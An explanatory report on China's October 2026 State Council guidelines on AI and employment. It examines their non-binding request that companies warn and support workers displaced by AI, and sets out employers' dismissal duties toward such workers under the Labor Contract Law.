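# Employer duties toward workers displaced by AI under China's October 2026 employment guidelines

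## The October 2026 guidelines and the system they enter

When a company in China replaces staff with artificial intelligence (AI), its duties toward those workers come from general labor law, above all the Labor Contract Law, which took effect in 2008 and does not mention AI. In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, which serves China's cabinet, issued policy guidelines on AI and employment. One sentence encourages companies that roll out AI on a large scale to tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. That sentence creates no legal duty on its own. How much it helps a worker depends on the guidelines' rank among Chinese legal texts and on the rights and institutions that already existed.

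### Issuer, addressees and contents

The full title translates roughly as "Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development". The document number is Guobanfa [2026] No. 29, where "Guobanfa" marks a text from the General Office rather than from the State Council itself, whose texts are marked "Guofa". The official text, which the news portal Phoenix reprinted in full (凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文* (2026)), is dated 16 October 2026 and records the State Council's consent. The government published it on 23 October.

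The guidelines are addressed to government bodies, not companies. The opening line, which in Chinese official documents of this kind names the bodies that must act, lists the governments of the provinces, autonomous regions and centrally administered municipalities, and the ministries, commissions and agencies under the State Council. The closing part requires them to carry out the guidelines according to local conditions. It makes the departments for human resources and social security and those for development and reform, which handle economic planning, responsible for coordination at every level of government. It sets no deadlines or numerical targets. Companies will therefore encounter the guidelines mostly through the way their province or city implements them.

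The body of the text consists of 18 numbered tasks in six areas:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Job creation through AI | 1: jobs in emerging fields; 2: support for small firms; 3: new forms of entrepreneurship; 4: new occupations |
| An employment-friendly path of AI adoption | 5: jobs in traditional industries; 6: slowing the displacement of workers; 7: employment risk assessment |
| Workers' digital skills | 8: education of AI specialists; 9: AI training programs |
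| Employment services | 10: AI in the delivery of employment policy; 11: smarter job services; 12: support for workers changing jobs |
| Labor rights and social security | 13: workers' rights where people work alongside machines; 14: social insurance for flexible workers; 15: income distribution |
| Monitoring and response | 16: early warning of job losses; 17: research and surveys; 18: response to employment risks |

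Most of the guidelines deal with creating jobs. Task 1, for instance, encourages the eastern provinces to build up the core AI industry and steers data labeling and smart device manufacturing toward the central and western regions. Task 2 is meant to give small firms access to cheap, lightweight AI tools so that they can hire more people. About a third of the tasks (6, 7, 12 and 16 to 18) deal directly with the risk that AI will cost people their jobs. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the aim as a shift from responding to layoffs to steering AI so that it creates and upgrades jobs and displaces fewer workers.

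The General Office can give orders to its own subordinates. Under task 9, local governments running digital skills courses must keep them close to what the AI labor market demands, and under task 12, officials are to provide eligible displaced workers with career guidance, training and job referrals. Task 13 has officials press companies to secure their workers' pay, rest and workplace safety "in accordance with law", which companies would have to do even without the guidelines. Task 6 uses a weaker verb, "encourage" (鼓励), in asking companies to warn and support affected workers, and it cites no law.

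### Where the guidelines rank

China's Legislation Law ranks legal texts. The constitution comes first, followed by laws, such as the Labor Contract Law, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Administrative regulations rank next. The State Council adopts them and the premier promulgates them by decree, as with the 2008 regulations that implement the Labor Contract Law. Ministries may issue rules within their own fields, and provinces and larger cities have their own regulations and rules, which must not conflict with national laws or administrative regulations. The Supreme People's Court also issues judicial interpretations, which courts follow when they apply a law.

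Normative documents rank below all of these. They are the many opinions, notices and plans that Chinese authorities use to guide administration without legislating, and they include the October guidelines. Although the State Council stands above every ministry, a ministry rule outranks an opinion from the State Council's General Office because of how the opinion is issued. The State Council's administrative regulations go through a formal drafting process and are issued by a decree signed by the premier, whereas the General Office sent out the guidelines as an official circular.

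The distinction matters to employers because the General Office's own 2018 notice on normative documents barred government bodies from using them to reduce the lawful rights of citizens and companies, or to add to their obligations, without a legal basis. A compulsory duty to warn staff before an AI rollout would therefore have needed a law or regulation behind it. Within the administration, however, such a document counts as an instruction from above, and provinces commonly respond with implementation plans. For example, Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* reports that in October 2025, two months after the State Council issued an earlier AI policy, Hunan Province published an implementation plan that included employment risk assessments for AI applications.

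### Contracts, dismissal and disputes

The binding rules start with the employment contract. An employer must sign a written contract within one month of the day a worker starts. An employer that misses this deadline owes double wages for each further month without a contract, up to the end of the first year. After that, the law treats the two sides as having an open-ended contract. Contracts may also run for a fixed term or until a particular job is finished.

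Chinese law gives employers no general right to dismiss at will. An employer that wants to end a contract early against the worker's wishes must cite a statutory ground and follow the procedure attached to it. The grounds include serious misconduct and a material change in objective circumstances that makes the contract impossible to perform. Employers who have replaced someone with software tend to cite the second. Several lawful grounds require the employer to pay severance, generally one month's wage per year of service. If the employer had no valid ground or skipped the procedure, the termination is unlawful, and the worker may demand either reinstatement or twice the severance.

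An employer must also notify the official trade union of its reasons before dismissing a worker unilaterally. The union may object if it sees a breach of law or contract, and the employer must consider the objection and reply in writing, but the union cannot veto the dismissal. Company-level unions must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which is the only union organization the law permits and works under the leadership of the Communist Party.

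The government bodies a displaced worker is most likely to deal with are the human resources authorities, meaning the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and its provincial and local departments. They administer unemployment insurance, run public job services and inspect employers for breaches of labor law. Local departments also house the commissions that arbitrate labor disputes. The October guidelines put these same authorities in charge of coordination, so they promote voluntary support for displaced workers as well as enforcing employers' mandatory duties.

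A worker who contests a dismissal may try mediation first, but must go through arbitration before suing. A labor dispute arbitration commission hears the case and charges no fee. The worker must apply within one year of when they knew or should have known that the employer had infringed their rights. The commission should decide within 45 days of accepting the case, but may take up to 15 more in complicated cases. A party that rejects the award then has 15 days to sue in a local court, which hears the dispute afresh. The losing party can appeal once, normally to the intermediate court, whose judgment is final.

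An exception that favors workers makes the award binding on the employer at once for certain claims, such as those for smaller sums of pay or severance. The worker may still sue, but the employer can only ask the intermediate court to set the award aside on narrow grounds, such as a misapplication of law or a serious procedural fault. At each stage the question is whether the employer kept to the contract and the law, so a worker whose only complaint is that the company ignored an "encouragement" would have little basis for a claim.

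### From the "AI+" opinions to the guidelines

The guidelines followed more than a year of policy documents that promoted AI across the economy and expressed growing concern about its effect on jobs. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through nearly every industry and to raise the penetration rate of new smart devices and software agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A short passage on work supported using AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of labor and called for steering innovation toward fields with high potential for creating jobs, but it placed no duties on employers toward their existing staff.

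On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced at a press conference that it was drafting a document on the impact of AI on the job market (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). Its spokesman, Cui Pengcheng, spoke there of building an "employment-friendly" mode of development (Huanqiu, 2026, *聚焦稳就业保权益 一揽子民生政策将出*), and the phrase later appeared in the guidelines' title.

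The five-year plan for the employment-first strategy (Guofa [2026] No. 16) came out in June, after a broader action plan on jobs in May. The plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), makes high-quality and full employment a priority goal of economic policy up to 2030, asks officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly shrink employment, and calls for a system of early warning and response for job risks from AI. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* points out that much of this was still intention, since the plan orders research into a system for monitoring AI's effects that did not yet exist. The plan also drops the previous plan's numerical target for new urban jobs.

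Much of the October text brings together policies that ministries had already announced. In July, the ministry filled in some of the outline with its own five-year plan. 吴 (2026), in *实施人工智能就业创造计划 促进高质量充分就业*, reported for Science and Technology Daily that the plan announced one program to create AI jobs in emerging fields, another to find digital jobs in traditional industries and a third to help workers move to new posts. Tasks 1, 5 and 12 of the October guidelines cover the same areas. Some of the language dates from the June plan. 张 (2026), in *未来5年就业优先怎么干*, quoted passages from that plan in the National Business Daily about opening "new space" for AI employment in emerging fields and directing innovation resources to where they can create most jobs. Tasks 1 and 7 repeat both phrases almost word for word. On 10 October, six days before the date on the guidelines, officials told a press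 conference about a coming campaign to promote employment amid the development of AI, as 张 and 王 (2026), in *我国将开展适应人工智能发展促就业行动*, reported for Xinhua, the state news agency.

### AI adoption and the concern about jobs

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), carried on the government's English-language website, reported official figures on the spread of AI alongside the guidelines. The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion US dollars) in 2025, and more than 6,200 AI companies were operating in the country. Among manufacturers that earn 20 million yuan or more a year from their main business, over 30 percent had adopted AI by the end of 2025. This adoption figure is the closest to the subject of task 6, but it excludes small factories and the whole service sector, and it doesn't show how many workers, if any, the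 manufacturers replaced. Xinhua also cited a rise of nearly 790 percent in new AI-related job postings on the recruitment platform Maimai between January and July, compared with a year earlier, but gave no count of jobs lost.

General labor statistics did not show a crisis either. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, below the official target of around 5.5 percent, and was the same over the first five months of 2026, according to *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026). These averages do not show who lost work or why, but the government was acting mainly on what it expected to happen.

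In November 2025, Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning commission. In the translation by Geopolitechs, Gong warns that displacement is spreading from low-skilled work to middle- and high-skilled occupations, and lists assembly-line workers, software engineers, customer service staff and junior accountants among those hit first. He also writes that the law, the monitoring of job losses and the training system have all fallen behind the technology. Experts affiliated with the human resources ministry were more hopeful. They argued that new AI-related jobs could match or outnumber those lost, and that the main difficulty was the delay before the new jobs appeared. Even on that view, displaced workers would need support in the meantime.

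China's party leadership regards a surge in unemployment as a danger to social stability in a country with a workforce of more than 700 million, as The Next Web notes. A property slump and falling corporate profits had already weakened the job market when AI began to affect it. When the June plan came out, a planning commission official acknowledged constant pressure to keep employment stable and persistent mismatches between workers and jobs (刘, 2026, *国务院印发规划*).

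Nobody in this debate could reliably estimate the job losses to come. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Cai Fang, a labor economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the impact highly uncertain at the 2026 Bund Summit and urged the government to lay the institutional groundwork before people felt it. He had earlier suggested that the visible effects might be only the beginning.

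## What the guidelines ask employers to do

Only the last of Task 6's three sentences concerns how companies should treat workers whose jobs AI may take. It begins "encourage companies to explore establishing an unemployment buffer period system". In Phoenix's reprint of the official text, the rest of the sentence lists two steps for companies to take "in the course of rolling out and applying AI on a large scale": "inform affected workers in advance" and "provide employment support for transition and job transfer". The General Office does not ask companies to do anything for displaced staff elsewhere in the 18 tasks.

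### The wording of the request

"Encourage" (鼓励) leaves the choice to the company. "Explore" (探索) weakens the request further, since Chinese officials use the word for arrangements that have no settled model yet. It is unclear how much of the sentence "explore" covers. Notice and support may be what a buffer period consists of, in which case all of it is experimental, or companies may be able to start giving notice and support right away, with only the buffer period still to be worked out. *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), an explainer from the Beijing News (新京报), leans toward the first reading, treating both the period's length and the help workers get during it as part of the buffer-period idea.

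The request is not binding under either reading, so the choice between them makes no legal difference. Zhang Ying (2026) notes in *人工智能就业风险审查*, an analysis for Internet Law Review, that the guidelines also contain no penalties.

The request applies when a company rolls out AI "on a large scale" (大规模), but the General Office gives no threshold and does not say what to measure. A bank that puts an AI assistant on every employee's computer has rolled out AI widely, perhaps without cutting any jobs. A translation agency might replace its whole staff of eight with one software subscription. If scale means how widely the technology is used, the request covers the bank and probably not the agency; if it means the share of workers who lose their jobs, the reverse is true. The Shanghai news outlet 看看新闻Knews expects local rules and companies' self-discipline to settle the meaning (*失业缓冲期首现国家政策文件 应对AI岗位冲击*,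 2026).

"In advance" isn't tied to a specific event either. The notice could come before the rollout, a change in a worker's duties or the end of their contract, which may be many months apart. Because the sentence places the notice "in the course of" the rollout, a company could warn one department when the system is already running in another. The General Office doesn't prescribe a form, so a personal letter, a staff meeting or a post on the company intranet would do. It also doesn't list what the notice should include, such as which jobs will go and when.

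The phrase "affected workers" (受影响劳动者) could be read broadly or narrowly. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labor and Social Security quoted by 新京报, says that AI at this stage mostly replaces particular tasks, and that most jobs still have complex parts that need a person. Someone who loses half of their tasks, and a bonus with them, is affected in the ordinary sense, but the General Office may have meant only people whose jobs disappear. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers agency workers, who work at one company under a contract with another. The word for "companies" (企业) also limits which employers are covered, since it does not ordinarily include public hospitals, schools or government offices.

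### What a buffer period might consist of

The guidelines do not define the unemployment buffer period. As 新京报 points out, they set no national length or wage standard for it, so workers cannot yet treat it as a general entitlement of fixed length. 看看新闻Knews adds that nobody has settled how to hold companies accountable for it.

The General Office did not specify whether the buffer period falls before or after the employment contract ends, though its request for advance notice suggests that it meant the time before dismissal. While the contract runs, existing law requires the employer to keep paying wages and social insurance contributions, but it would be unclear how much the employer may pay workers when it no longer has their usual work for them. After the contract ends, the employer would owe nothing beyond any severance unless it had promised more, and the worker would have to rely on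 savings and unemployment benefits.

Guo, a graduate in Japanese from Guangdong, lost her job to AI before the guidelines came out, and her case shows how small a buffer can be. She translated and checked subtitles for a company that sold short dramas abroad. At first she corrected the AI's translations, but then the company gave both translation and checking to the AI to save on labor costs, and cut her job. The company kept her on for another month while she looked for work, but only because she negotiated it. That gave her some time and income, but no training and no other post at the company. It was also about as long as the 30 days' notice that the Labor Contract Law already requires for some dismissals. 新京报 argues that workers need more than time, including jobs to apply for, training they can finish, and clear terms for wages and social insurance.

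### Retraining, and how news reports rendered the request

Task 6 refers to "employment support for transition and job transfer" (转型转岗就业支持) and does not mention training. The phrase is broad enough to include a course, but a company could instead offer only a list of vacancies or an introduction to another employer. Still, a common reading is that the guidelines encourage companies to retrain displaced workers. 看看新闻Knews, for example, lists "job-transfer training" among the things companies should provide.

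A company that trains its staff is doing what task 6 encourages, but so is one that helps them in other ways. The common reading does have a reasonable basis. The heading of task 12 contains the same phrase, and the text beneath it lists skills training along with career guidance, job referrals and help with starting a business, so the General Office treats training as one form of such support. But task 12 describes services that officials provide, and only to eligible workers. Task 9 likewise gives local governments the job of organizing AI skills courses, and task 7 uses the phrase for work assigned to "relevant departments".

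Even careful commentators depart from the official text on the buffer period. Zhang Ying treats it as part of the same package as the guidance, training and unemployment insurance in task 12. A professor at Renmin University, writing in China Education Daily (*有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响*, 2026), keeps training and the buffer period separate but omits the words "encourage" and "explore". He recommends that companies set up a buffer period, tell workers beforehand and support their move to other work, which is firmer than the official text.

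English-language reports differ more from the Chinese text. Yicai Global comes closest, saying that companies "are also encouraged" to give notice and to support workers' transition to new roles. It lists training separately, among the services for displaced workers, but omits the buffer period. Zhang and Fan's summary says the guidelines "urge employers" to act, which is stronger than 鼓励, and describes the support as help in finding new jobs, which could make a reader overlook transfers within the same company. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) uses an even stronger verb in its headline, though its opening sentence has the General Office "asking" employers. It also places the notice "before" large-scale deployments, which is a stricter timetable than the Chinese wording supports.

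Readers of the state media's English summaries could miss this request. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) lists the 18 tasks largely by their headings. It reduces task 6 to a call for "easing job displacement pressures", without mentioning companies, notice or a buffer period. Xinhua condenses the task in much the same way.

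### Addressees and verbs

The General Office uses firmer language only for officials. In the 18 tasks it uses 要 ("must") only twice, for "relevant departments" in task 7 and for local governments in task 9. Companies appear as organizations for officials to encourage, support, guide or supervise. Many sentences have no grammatical subject, as is usual in Chinese policy documents, and the governments and ministries named in the opening line are responsible for what these sentences call for.

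| Task | Who should act | What they should do | Key wording | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Officials | Promote AI first in jobs that are hazardous or short of labor | 优先, "give priority to" | Instruction without a target |
| 6 | Officials | Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI use in labor-intensive industries | 稳慎把握, "manage steadily and prudently" | Instruction with wide discretion |
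| 6 | Companies | Try out a buffer period, give advance notice, support moves to other work | 鼓励…探索, "encourage … to explore" | Voluntary |
| 7 | Officials who review certain AI projects | Assess the risk to jobs during the review | 同步开展, "carry out at the same time" | Instruction |
| 7 | "Relevant departments" | Coordinate job support where such projects threaten employment | 要, "must" | Firm instruction |
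| 9 | Local governments | Keep digital skills courses close to demand in the AI field | 要, "must" | Firm instruction |
| 12 | Officials | Give eligible displaced workers guidance, training, job referrals and startup support | 按规定, "according to the rules" | Instruction, within existing eligibility rules |
| 13 | Officials | Make companies respect workers' rights to pay, rest and workplace safety | 督促…依法, "supervise … in accordance with law" | Instruction to officials; the law already binds companies |
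| 15 | Companies | Invest more in public-interest AI technology, services and open-source communities | 鼓励, "encourage" | Voluntary |

Labor inspectors can already act against an employer that withholds the pay mentioned in task 13, but not against one that merely ignores task 6's request for advance notice.

The sentence on labor-intensive industries could matter more to workers than the request for notice, because slower adoption would delay job losses. Zhang Ying takes it to mean that efficiency alone should not determine how fast AI is adopted in industries that employ many people. She describes scope, intensity and pace as settings that officials can adjust rather than as orders. The General Office names no industries and gives officials no new power to stop a private company from buying software.

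The sentence may also conflict with the previous one, which prioritizes AI where labor is short. Clothing manufacture is labor-intensive, so officials should be careful about automation there. But Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told reporters that clothing makers constantly need new workers because of retirements and staff turnover. The same sewing workshop could therefore qualify for both priority and caution, and the guidelines include no rule for choosing between them.

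### Where the buffer period came from

*AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026), a post by the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), describes the guidelines as the first national policy document to use the term "unemployment buffer period". Jiangsu Province had already included such a scheme in its employment measures in September. It is unclear who coined the term. Several earlier proposals had also addressed how to move people from one job to the next, and most of them relied more on the state.

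In March 2025 Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the voice-recognition company iFlytek and a deputy to the National People's Congress, called for special insurance against unemployment caused by AI. Asia Insurance Review's *Proposal for AI unemployment insurance gains momentum in China* (2025) presented it as a way to keep society stable while the technology advanced. The government would lead the program and commercial insurers would run it, according to Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* Liu also wanted a dedicated fund for the jobs most at risk and free AI training for people on low incomes.

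Liu proposed that companies using AI at scale submit reports on how many jobs they had displaced and how they planned to get those people back into work. This would give outsiders a figure to check. Under task 6, a company tells its workers but need not tell anyone else. Another proposal at the 2025 meetings combined tax incentives, retraining and wage subsidies with possible limits on automation in certain jobs. Lawfare, a US website on law and security, attributes that proposal to an unnamed official.

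A year later Ma Yide, a law dean at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and also a deputy, proposed that companies bear more of the cost. He wanted a formal category of "technology-driven unemployment", with longer unemployment benefits and a living subsidy during training. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* describes two ways he suggested to fund this: higher social insurance contributions from companies that use AI beyond a certain scale, or a fund paid for by companies that benefit from AI. A company whose project destroyed more jobs than it created would also have to put money into retraining people and finding them new work. Task 6, by contrast, does not require companies to spend anything.

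In June 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, argued that governments should put stronger social safety nets ahead of more direct investment in AI. Caixin Global's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) reports that she raised the possibility of an "AI substitution tax" as part of this.

One advantage of a company scheme over insurance is that it can begin while people still have a job, since the employer knows before anyone else which posts it means to cut. Zhang Ying also makes an economic case for it. The company keeps the savings from AI, while displaced workers and public funds bear the costs of the job search, the lost value of old skills and the gaps in social insurance. A buffer period would make the company pay part of these costs.

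This approach is weak because the worker's protection depends on the employer's finances and goodwill. A firm that automates because it is short of money is the least able to keep paying people whose work it no longer needs, whereas an insurance fund could cover them on the same terms as other firms' workers. Zhang Ying accepts that individual companies cannot manage the transition alone and calls for public money, retraining and transitional subsidies as well. The Renmin professor proposes a similar division, in which companies would run the buffer period and the government would look into income support for people between jobs. The October guidelines include the buffer period as a suggestion to companies. For income support, task 12 relies on existing unemployment insurance, which officials must pay on time and in full to those who qualify.

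### An example: a customer service team of 200

Suppose an online retailer with 2,000 employees wants to replace its 200-person customer service team with an AI system. The project would cut a tenth of the workforce and an entire department, so most people would call it large-scale, although no official threshold confirms this.

If the retailer followed the sentence fully, it would speak to all 200 before the system took its first inquiry. It would explain which kinds of inquiry the AI would take over, on what dates, and how many posts would remain. It would then set a buffer period, perhaps six months, and keep everyone on normal wages and social insurance throughout. The guidelines don't suggest a length for this period. Some of the team could move to work on the AI system itself. At JD.com, a large e-commerce company, a customer service worker called Yuchen became an AI trainer after nearly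 ten years of answering customers. He finds the AI's wrong answers and corrects them by updating its material and adjusting its settings. JD says it has helped several thousand customer service staff into new or upgraded roles in about two years.

The retailer would not need 200 AI trainers, though. For the other workers, full support would mean openings in other departments, paid time for interviews, introductions to other employers and contact with the local human resources authorities. The retailer might also offer training. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues that workers have a better chance of staying with their company if they are retrained while AI is being introduced, rather than after their jobs have gone.

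The retailer could do the minimum at almost no cost. A month before the change, it could email the team about it, with a list of vacancies and a link to a public job site. The workers would have been told in advance and given some support, so the retailer could plausibly claim to have done both things that task 6 describes. If it planned to dismiss them with 30 days' written notice anyway, one letter to each worker could serve both purposes. It might also offer transfers that few would accept, such as night shifts in a distant warehouse. Yang Fuwei, a law professor at Southwest University, warns companies against using transfers to pressure people into leaving.

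The retailer could also ignore the sentence, switch the system on and tell the team afterwards. No authority could fine it for disregarding task 6. It would still need a statutory ground and the correct procedure to dismiss anyone, and cutting 200 jobs at once would normally trigger the rules on economic layoffs. Workers could rely on the same rules if the company had followed task 6 fully or minimally, but its efforts to find them other work might count in its favor in arbitration.

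The retailer could also reach the same result more slowly by freezing hiring and letting the AI take over the work of each person who leaves, since customer service teams tend to lose people steadily. Bao mentions hiring freezes as one way companies adjust. After a few years the team might be gone without any dismissals, and the retailer could argue that it never had any "affected workers" to inform.

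## Dismissing an individual worker under the Labor Contract Law

When an AI system has taken over one person's work, an employer that does not want to wait for the worker to leave has four main options under the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), the amended text in force since July 2013. The two sides can agree to change the contract (Article 35) or end it (Article 36). Without the worker's agreement, the employer can dismiss someone who remains incompetent after training or a transfer (Article 40(2)), or cite a material change in objective circumstances after talks on changing the contract have failed (Article 40(3)). Introducing AI is not in itself a statutory ground for dismissal, as 新京报 points out. Larger cuts may come under Article 41, which has its own threshold and procedure.

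| Route | Conditions | Notice | Severance | Open for protected workers (Article 42)? | Prior notice to the union (Article 43)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed contract, Article 35 | Both sides agree in writing | None | None, since the job continues | Yes | No |
| Agreed termination, Article 36 | Both sides agree | None | Yes, if the employer proposed it | Yes | No |
| Incompetence, Article 40(2) | Worker fails at the job, gets training or a transfer, and fails again | 30 days in writing, or one month's pay | Yes | No | Yes |
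| Material change, Article 40(3) | Major change, contract impossible to perform, talks on changing it fail | 30 days in writing, or one month's pay | Yes | No | Yes |

### Agreeing on a new job or an exit

An employer with other work to offer can use Article 35 to change a worker's contract by agreement. Job content, workplace and pay are all compulsory terms of a Chinese employment contract, so moving a translator to data labeling on a lower wage normally needs her consent. If she refuses, the employer must keep to the existing contract or try another route. 周 (2026) reported in the Workers' Daily article *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* that Cheng Huibing, a judge at Beijing's Third Intermediate People's Court, advises companies to try transfers, training and negotiated changes before considering dismissal.

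Judges give employers some room to transfer workers without their consent. A judge in Yantai, Shandong Province, advised that companies may make reasonable transfers for business reasons, but they must explain the move and may not use it to push someone out, cut wages sharply or make the work much harder (水母网, *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工*, 2026).

The law requires changes to a labor contract to be in writing, but under a 2020 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an oral change is still valid if its content is lawful and both sides have followed it for more than a month. A worker who tries out a new AI-assisted role and objects only after two months may therefore struggle to get the old role back.

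Accepting lower pay also reduces any later severance, which is based on the worker's average wage over the 12 months before the contract ends. Suppose a worker with six years' service agrees to move from 20,000 to 15,000 yuan a month, and the company ends the new job a year later. She would get seven months' wages at the lower rate, or 105,000 yuan. If the company had lawfully dismissed her instead of moving her, she would have received six months' wages at the old rate, or 120,000 yuan.

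The simplest way to end a contract is by mutual agreement under Article 36, which the two sides can reach at any time and for any reason. The employer owes severance only if it proposed the termination, so it has a motive to ask the worker for a resignation letter citing "personal reasons". A worker who signs one may lose the severance as well as unemployment benefits, which go only to people who lost their jobs involuntarily.

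An employer and a worker can settle on more than the statutory amount. Chinese lawyers and human resources managers express severance in terms of "N", meaning one month's wage for each year of service. "N+1" is severance plus a month's pay in place of notice, and "2N" is the double severance for unlawful termination. A company with a doubtful case under Article 40(3) has reason to offer an amount between the two to avoid a dispute. A signed settlement normally binds the worker. However, under the 2020 interpretation, a court can set it aside for serious misunderstanding or obvious unfairness, and will not uphold one the employer obtained by fraud or coercion.

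An employer can also let a fixed-term contract run out. It then usually owes severance, unless it offered to renew on the same or better terms and the worker declined. The employer may not have this option after ten years' continuous service or two consecutive fixed terms, when a worker can generally insist on an open-ended contract.

### Incompetence after training or a transfer

To dismiss someone under Article 40(2), an employer must show twice that the worker is incompetent. After first showing that the worker cannot do the job, the employer must provide training or move the worker to another post. It can dismiss the worker under this article only if they still cannot do the work. Dismissing someone straight after a bad review is therefore unlawful, even if the review was fair.

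Article 40(2) thus requires the employer to train or transfer the worker in a case where task 6 would only encourage support. Either step is enough, and the law sets no minimum length or standard for the training. A two-day course might satisfy the wording, although a court could doubt that it gave the worker a real chance.

Incompetence is rarely a suitable ground for dismissing a worker whom AI has replaced. A subtitler whose translations were good last year does not become incompetent because software now produces them more cheaply. A 1994 Ministry of Labor explanation of the Labor Law, an older statute still in force, described incompetence as failure to complete the tasks in the contract or the workload of colleagues in the same kind of post. It also barred employers from deliberately raising quotas so that workers could not meet them. Under that standard, an employer could hardly show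 incompetence by comparing a human translator's daily output with a machine's.

Incompetence is a more plausible ground for dismissal when AI changes a job without eliminating it. For example, an accounting firm might move its work onto an AI system and train everyone to check the results. If one accountant still misses errors that her colleagues catch, the firm could argue incompetence, provided that checking the system's work is part of the job she agreed to do.

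Zhang Ying warns that a company replacing a worker with AI can cite poor performance or a reorganization instead, and that a court will then look mainly at whether it followed the procedure. In her view, companies that openly admit to replacing people with AI are the most likely to lose, so employers may still prefer to give another reason.

### Material change in objective circumstances

Article 40(3) allows dismissal only if the objective circumstances on which the two sides based the contract have changed greatly and the change has made the contract impossible to perform. The employer must also have negotiated with the worker over changing the contract and failed to reach agreement. The law does not define "objective circumstances".

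The Ministry of Labor defined "objective circumstances" in the same 1994 explanation, in its comments on Article 26 of the Labor Law, which also uses the phrase. They are force majeure or "other situations" that make all or part of the contract impossible to perform, such as a company relocating, being absorbed by another company or transferring its assets. The ministry excluded the situations that the Labor Law lists as grounds for economic layoffs. *企业“组织架构调整”是否属于“客观情况发生重大变化”?*, by the Chinese law firm Guantao, reproduces the passage.

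Mondaq's *interpretation and application of the allowed dismissal due to great changes* describes this passage as the only official interpretation at national level. But it comes from a normative document written more than a decade before the Labor Contract Law. The words "such as" leave its list of examples open, and none of the examples concerns technology.

According to China Law Insight, lawyers generally see Article 40(3) as the labor-law version of the contract-law principle of "change of circumstances". The principle gives relief to a party when the basis of a contract changes in a way nobody foresaw. Under China's Civil Code, it does not cover ordinary commercial risk. This exclusion favors workers, because a company that buys software to save on wages has made a commercial choice.

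Courts and arbitrators in Beijing adopted a similar approach in April 2017, when they issued joint guidance to make rulings in the capital more consistent. Among other matters, the guidance settled the meaning of "major change" (Conventus Law, 2017). The change must be unforeseeable to both sides when they signed the contract. It must also prevent them from carrying out the main terms, or make it grossly unfair to continue, for example because of excessive cost. Typical cases are natural disasters, relocations or shutdowns that result from new laws or policies, and changes to a licensed operator's permitted business.

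An employer might cite the reference to cost and argue that human work has become far too expensive compared with AI. It would still have to show that it could not have foreseen this, which is harder for a contract signed in 2025 than for one signed in 2012.

Guantao defends a broader reading of "objective circumstances" in *申达劳动53:“客观情况”认定要点*, a commentary on a Suzhou dispute that did not involve AI. Orders at an electronics company fell sharply in 2012, and its board decided on a major reorganization. The company then tried to reach a termination agreement with Ding, who had worked there since 2001. The first-instance court held that objective circumstances must lie outside a company's control, as when a local government forces it to move or a new law ends one of its lines of business.

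The firm, Guantao, disagrees with the court. It argues that "objective" refers to the facts that existed when the worker signed the contract, regardless of what later changed them. On this reading, if the contract was for a post in a certain department, closing the department changes those facts, even though management made the decision. Guantao writes that the law requires a major change in objective circumstances but does not require the change itself to be objective. It adds that many final judgments have taken this view.

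The ministry's examples partly support Guantao's position, since companies often choose to relocate or sell assets. But a relocation or merger affects the whole business, and few companies would do either just to remove one employee. Management can abolish a single post quickly. If that always counted as a material change, an employer could create grounds for dismissal whenever it wanted, which would largely defeat the rule against dismissal at will.

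Courts have not settled the question for reorganizations in general. The law firm Guantao found opposite approaches in two cases from a set of 23 labor disputes published by the Supreme People's Court. In one, from 2015, a Shanghai appeal court found nothing unlawful in the dismissal of Liu, an employee since 2008 with an open-ended contract. The firm presents the two cases as showing a difference between southern and northern courts.

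Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, would exclude AI from Article 40 for a different reason. He told Zhou that the Labor Contract Law separates changes in "objective circumstances" in Article 40 from changes in "objective economic circumstances" in Article 41, which lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for economic layoffs. In his view, replacing people with AI is technological innovation and so belongs under Article 41.

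Shen's argument fits the structure of the law well, but the ministry's exclusion does not prove it. The exclusion referred to the layoff provision of the 1994 Labor Law, which covered companies close to bankruptcy or in serious difficulty. Technological innovation became a layoff ground only with the Labor Contract Law. Shen's reading would also leave most employers unable to dismiss a single worker over AI without the worker's consent, because Article 41 applies only to cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff. A firm with ten employees would reach that threshold by cutting one, but a firm with a thousand would have to cut 20. This is good for the individual worker, but it is odd that the larger firm could cite technological innovation only by cutting more people.

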